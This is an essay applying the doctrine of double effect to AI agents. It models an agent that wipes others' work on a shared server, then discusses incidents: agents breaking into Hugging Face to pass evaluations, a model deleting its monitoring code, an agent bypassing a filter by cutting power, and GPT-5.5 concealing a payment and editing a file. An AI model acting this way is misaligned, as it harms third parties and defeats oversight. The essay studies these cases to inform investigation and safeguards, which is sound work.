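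This is a good answer to anyone who thinks of a side effect as something an agent merely lets happen, but it doesn't show that the two men are alike in every way that matters. How each man would act in a situation where their choices would differ is a fact about him, even if that situation never arises. Perhaps we shouldn't blame him for it, but we would want to know it before dealing with him again.

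### Can an intention make an act wrong?

Double effect has lost support among moral philosophers. McMahan (2009) thinks it is probably now a minority position, and he defends it against its best-known critics in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*.

Thomson imagined a pilot asking whether he may bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital. On the traditional view, he may if he would be aiming at the facility, but not if he would be aiming at the children. Thomson thought it absurd that he should decide by looking inward for his intention, because the reasons for and against the raid are facts about the world. She also described Alfred, who wants his wife dead and buys what he thinks is poison but is in fact the only cure for her illness. Thomson thought it was surely permissible for him to give it to her.

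The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that a bad intention makes an act less good without making it impermissible. In his example, a woman saves the life of a man she hates, only to keep his heir, her political rival, from spending the inheritance on a campaign. She should still save him. Pomona College's *Scanlon on Intentions* (2019), a set of notes for an ethics course, gives the example of someone who phones his sick grandfather only to stop his mother nagging. He ought to call in a better spirit, but he shouldn't hang up.

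Kamm takes a similar position in a case where the harm is the agents' end. Some soldiers can defend their country against an unjust attack by setting off a bomb that will also kill civilians. The number of deaths is proportionate, but the civilians make up a large part of an ethnic group. The soldiers are too lazy to act for the sake of defence. They set off the bomb only because they want to destroy part of the group, and the military success is a side effect. The Genocide Convention makes this a crime. Kamm thinks it shouldn't be one, and that the act isn't even impermissible, because the facts that justify it remain true whether or not the soldiers care about them. We can still criticise the soldiers. She also allows that a bad intention may make an act more seriously wrong if it was already wrong for another reason, such as disproportionate harm.

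McMahan replies to Thomson that people usually decide what they may do before they form an intention, so they don't need to look inward. The terror bomber, however, already has a reason for bombing, and if he asks whether he may act on it, the answer is no. Similarly, Alfred, who mistakes his wife's medicine for poison, may give it to her, but not in order to kill her. What he may do depends on his options, not on which of them he is willing to take. His false belief complicates the case, because he can't aim to cure her with something he thinks is poison. Scanlon's rescuer is no problem for double effect, because there is nothing wrong with wanting to limit a rival's funds. She is like someone who refrains from stealing only for fear of prison.

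His main argument is that if intention makes no difference, it is hard to explain why terrorism is wrong when a just war that kills as many bystanders is not. Scanlon's explanation is that an act of war that kills civilians is justified only if it brings a military advantage, such as destroying weapons, and terror raids don't. The teacher and a student in the Pomona College course weren't sure that this rules out terror bombing, since getting the enemy to surrender is a military advantage.

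McMahan imagines an enemy government that must surrender if support for the war falls below a certain level in a referendum. A bomber wins the war by killing enough of the war's supporters, who are otherwise innocent. Scanlon would permit a raid that killed as many civilians while destroying weapons. Destroying weapons has no value except as a step towards winning, so McMahan can't see why leaving out that step should make the killing worse. Scanlon's principle therefore seems to permit the raid on the supporters, which most people would condemn. McMahan thinks intention explains these judgements better, though he concedes that he might not have thought to include it if he were designing morality from scratch.

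The lazy soldiers are a harder case for McMahan. He could say that they ought to set off the bomb for a better reason, but that if they won't, their country still needs them to set it off. He accepts something very close to this in another case, where a commander has to choose between a well-motivated pilot who will probably miss and a skilled one who wants to kill the children. McMahan thinks the skilled pilot would act impermissibly, but the commander may send him. He also says we should save 101 people from stumbling off a cliff rather than 100 from being pushed. The two sides can therefore agree about what ought to happen while disagreeing about how to describe the person who does it.

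The people who deploy an AI agent are more like the commander than the pilot. Even if McMahan is right about intention, their first concern should be the harm, and they can't excuse it by saying the agent didn't need it. In the stuck-program version, the agent could have asked everyone to save their work. McMahan quotes a later book in which Bennett says terror bombing may be morally all right, but not if the bomber feels no compunction and never looks for a less lethal alternative. Bennett applied the same conditions to the tactical bomber.

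Kamm describes a person who hates a whole group but sets out to kill only one member. He foresees that others will die too. He doesn't intend their deaths, but he would have been more careful if he hadn't hated them. His fault in those deaths is that he makes no effort to avoid them, and an AI agent can have the same defect without hating anyone.

### What each verdict predicts

If the agent caused the loss as a means to its goal, the behaviour should end when the loss no longer helps, as it did earlier when memory was added. We can also predict that the agent will threaten other people's work wherever that work takes up something the agent needs.

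If the loss was a side effect, extra memory won't help. The administrators could instead provide a command that closes only the frozen program. Suppose using it carries the same penalty as a restart. Both options are then worth 10 − 1 = 9, and an agent that gives no weight to the loss has no reason to choose one over the other. It might restart half the time and wipe everyone's results, even though it could have spared them without giving anything up.

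Let *h* be the number of points the agent subtracts for the loss, so restarting is worth 9 − *h*. The table shows how often the agent would still choose a restart over the harmless command under the noisy-choice model from earlier.

| Weight given to the loss (*h*) | Same penalty for both | Harmless command has 1 point more penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% |
| 1 | 27% | 50% |
| 4 | 2% | 5% |

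A harmless route is therefore a reliable remedy only if the agent gives the harm some weight or has another reason to prefer that route. Testers could measure *h* by increasing the penalty on the harmless command until the agent chose it only half the time. The extra penalty at that point would equal *h*. If *h* turned out to be 0, the administrators could raise the penalty for a restart. An increase from 1 to 6 would reduce restarts to 0.7%.

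An agent that used the loss as a means could be just as indifferent to a harmless way of freeing memory, but in its case the administrators can also remove the need for memory.

Neither verdict limits how much harm the agent will do. In both versions of the case, the agent will restart the server as long as *h* is no more than 7. If it subtracts 0.1 for each day of work lost, it will destroy up to 70 days of other people's work to finish one job. If it subtracts 0.01, it will destroy up to 700 days. If it subtracts nothing, there is no limit.

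When a harm serves as a means, the agent may even have a reason to limit it. If the agent could delete one user's results at a time, with a small penalty for each deletion, it would stop once there was room for its job. An agent that restarts the server to clear a frozen program wipes whatever is in memory and has no such reason to stop at a certain amount of damage.

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. Redwood Research's *Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 attacked the company. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI said the models were trying to complete cybersecurity evaluations. If so, the break-in was a means to that end, and any further harm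 to Hugging Face was probably a side effect. The incident was still the most severe activity of its kind that OpenAI had identified from its models.

Bennett's point about skilful pursuit also applies to software. Suppose a filter blocks the restart command, but the agent can cut the power instead, with a penalty of 3. Cutting the power is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and waiting is worth 2, so the agent will get round the filter whether it needs the loss or only the restart.

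### Why developers investigate incidents

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a developer needs to know why a model did something alarming to choose a sensible response. In its example, a model deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, perhaps because it was trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it was deliberately evading oversight, it will get round the filter, and the developer needs stronger and more expensive measures.

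The post calls a harmful act a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead. This differs from the distinction between side effects and means, because an agent that knowingly wipes everyone's results to clear a frozen program causes the loss as a side effect but not by mistake. A developer who takes "side effect" to mean "accident" will choose too weak a remedy. In the next table, the agent that makes the mistake is also trying to clear a frozen program.

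| How the agent came to wipe the results | Adding memory | Backing up the results | Telling the agent about the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a means | It stops | It looks for another way to free memory | No change, because it already knew |
| As a known side effect | No change | It restarts the server harmlessly | No change, because it already knew |
| By mistake | No change | It restarts the server harmlessly | It stops if it gives the loss enough weight |

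Lynch and colleagues likewise say that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the harm and proceeds. To tell the two apart, they consider what the model seemed to believe, what else it could have done, what it wrote in its reasoning and how it behaved in similar runs.

One of their scenarios shows how hard this can be. GPT-5.5 was helping a fictional founder close down his company. It sent 11 investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer hadn't approved, and drafted a reply to one of them that left out a $35,000 payment to the founder. It then removed the payment from a company file. GPT-5.5 never wrote that it was concealing fraud. In another run, it recognised that the figure was misleading and refused to send it. This shows that GPT-5.5 could notice the problem, but not that it did so in the first run.

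OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first understood the break-in primarily as a security issue. After investigating, it concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A security issue calls for fixing the flaw that let the agents out. The later diagnosis also raises the question of how the agents learned to behave this way. Axios reports evidence that OpenAI's training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment.

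*If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a company has many options short of withdrawing a profitable model, a step some people doubt any of this would persuade it to take. The company could, for example, accept a less useful model under closer monitoring, or give its safety team more staff and computing power. Investigators can help only if the developer has kept what they need to repeat the incident, including the transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time.

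### When "it was only confused" is too easy

Alarming behaviour often comes from confusion. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which such behaviour turned out to have a benign cause. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 appeared to protect its developer, Anthropic, by making up web search results after it found damaging claims about the company. The model had mistaken the claims for a prompt injection, text planted to manipulate it, which it had been trained to ignore.

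A record like this gives people good reason to be sceptical of the next accusation. The post warns that this scepticism will also make a real case harder to establish, especially because a capable misaligned model would probably act where it had plausible deniability. It would have chosen a situation in which its behaviour could be explained as mere confusion.

Failing to find evidence of bad intent may not help much either. Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that a model is working against its developer, and they give it an opportunity to cover its tracks. Such a model would take the opportunity 30% of the time, and an innocent one never would. If the model doesn't take it, the chance that it is working against its developer falls only to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.90), or about 7%. The post advises investigators to change their minds very little when a predicted sign of misalignment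 fails to appear, unless they have good reason to think the test would have revealed it.

The day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, quoted the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who denied that the agent had gone rogue. He said it had been given a task and had basically cheated to complete it. This may be a fair description of the agent's goal, but an agent that will break into a company to pass a test is dangerous even if it has no other goal. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's own report for treating the problem as mostly prosaic and quoting almost none of the models' reasoning.

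Outside investigators are one protection against convenient explanations. OpenAI gave Redwood Research's investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and the investigators recommend bringing in independent researchers early. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports a similar call from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and in some of them the agents tried to hide what they had done.

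Other researchers worry more about the opposite error. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, recommends that researchers avoid the language of intent unless they have evidence of the mechanism that caused the behaviour, and that they list two to five other explanations, such as confusion, role-play or following instructions. Listing other explanations is good practice, but a developer shouldn't accept confusion by default whenever the evidence of intent falls short, because confusion is also a claim about what caused the behaviour and needs evidence too.

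Investigators can test the claim that an agent was confused by correcting the supposed misunderstanding and running the model again. The agent on the shared server had read a notice saying that the other users' results were stored only in memory. Anyone who claims it was confused should say what it misunderstood and show that it leaves the server alone when a clearer notice explains what a restart would destroy.
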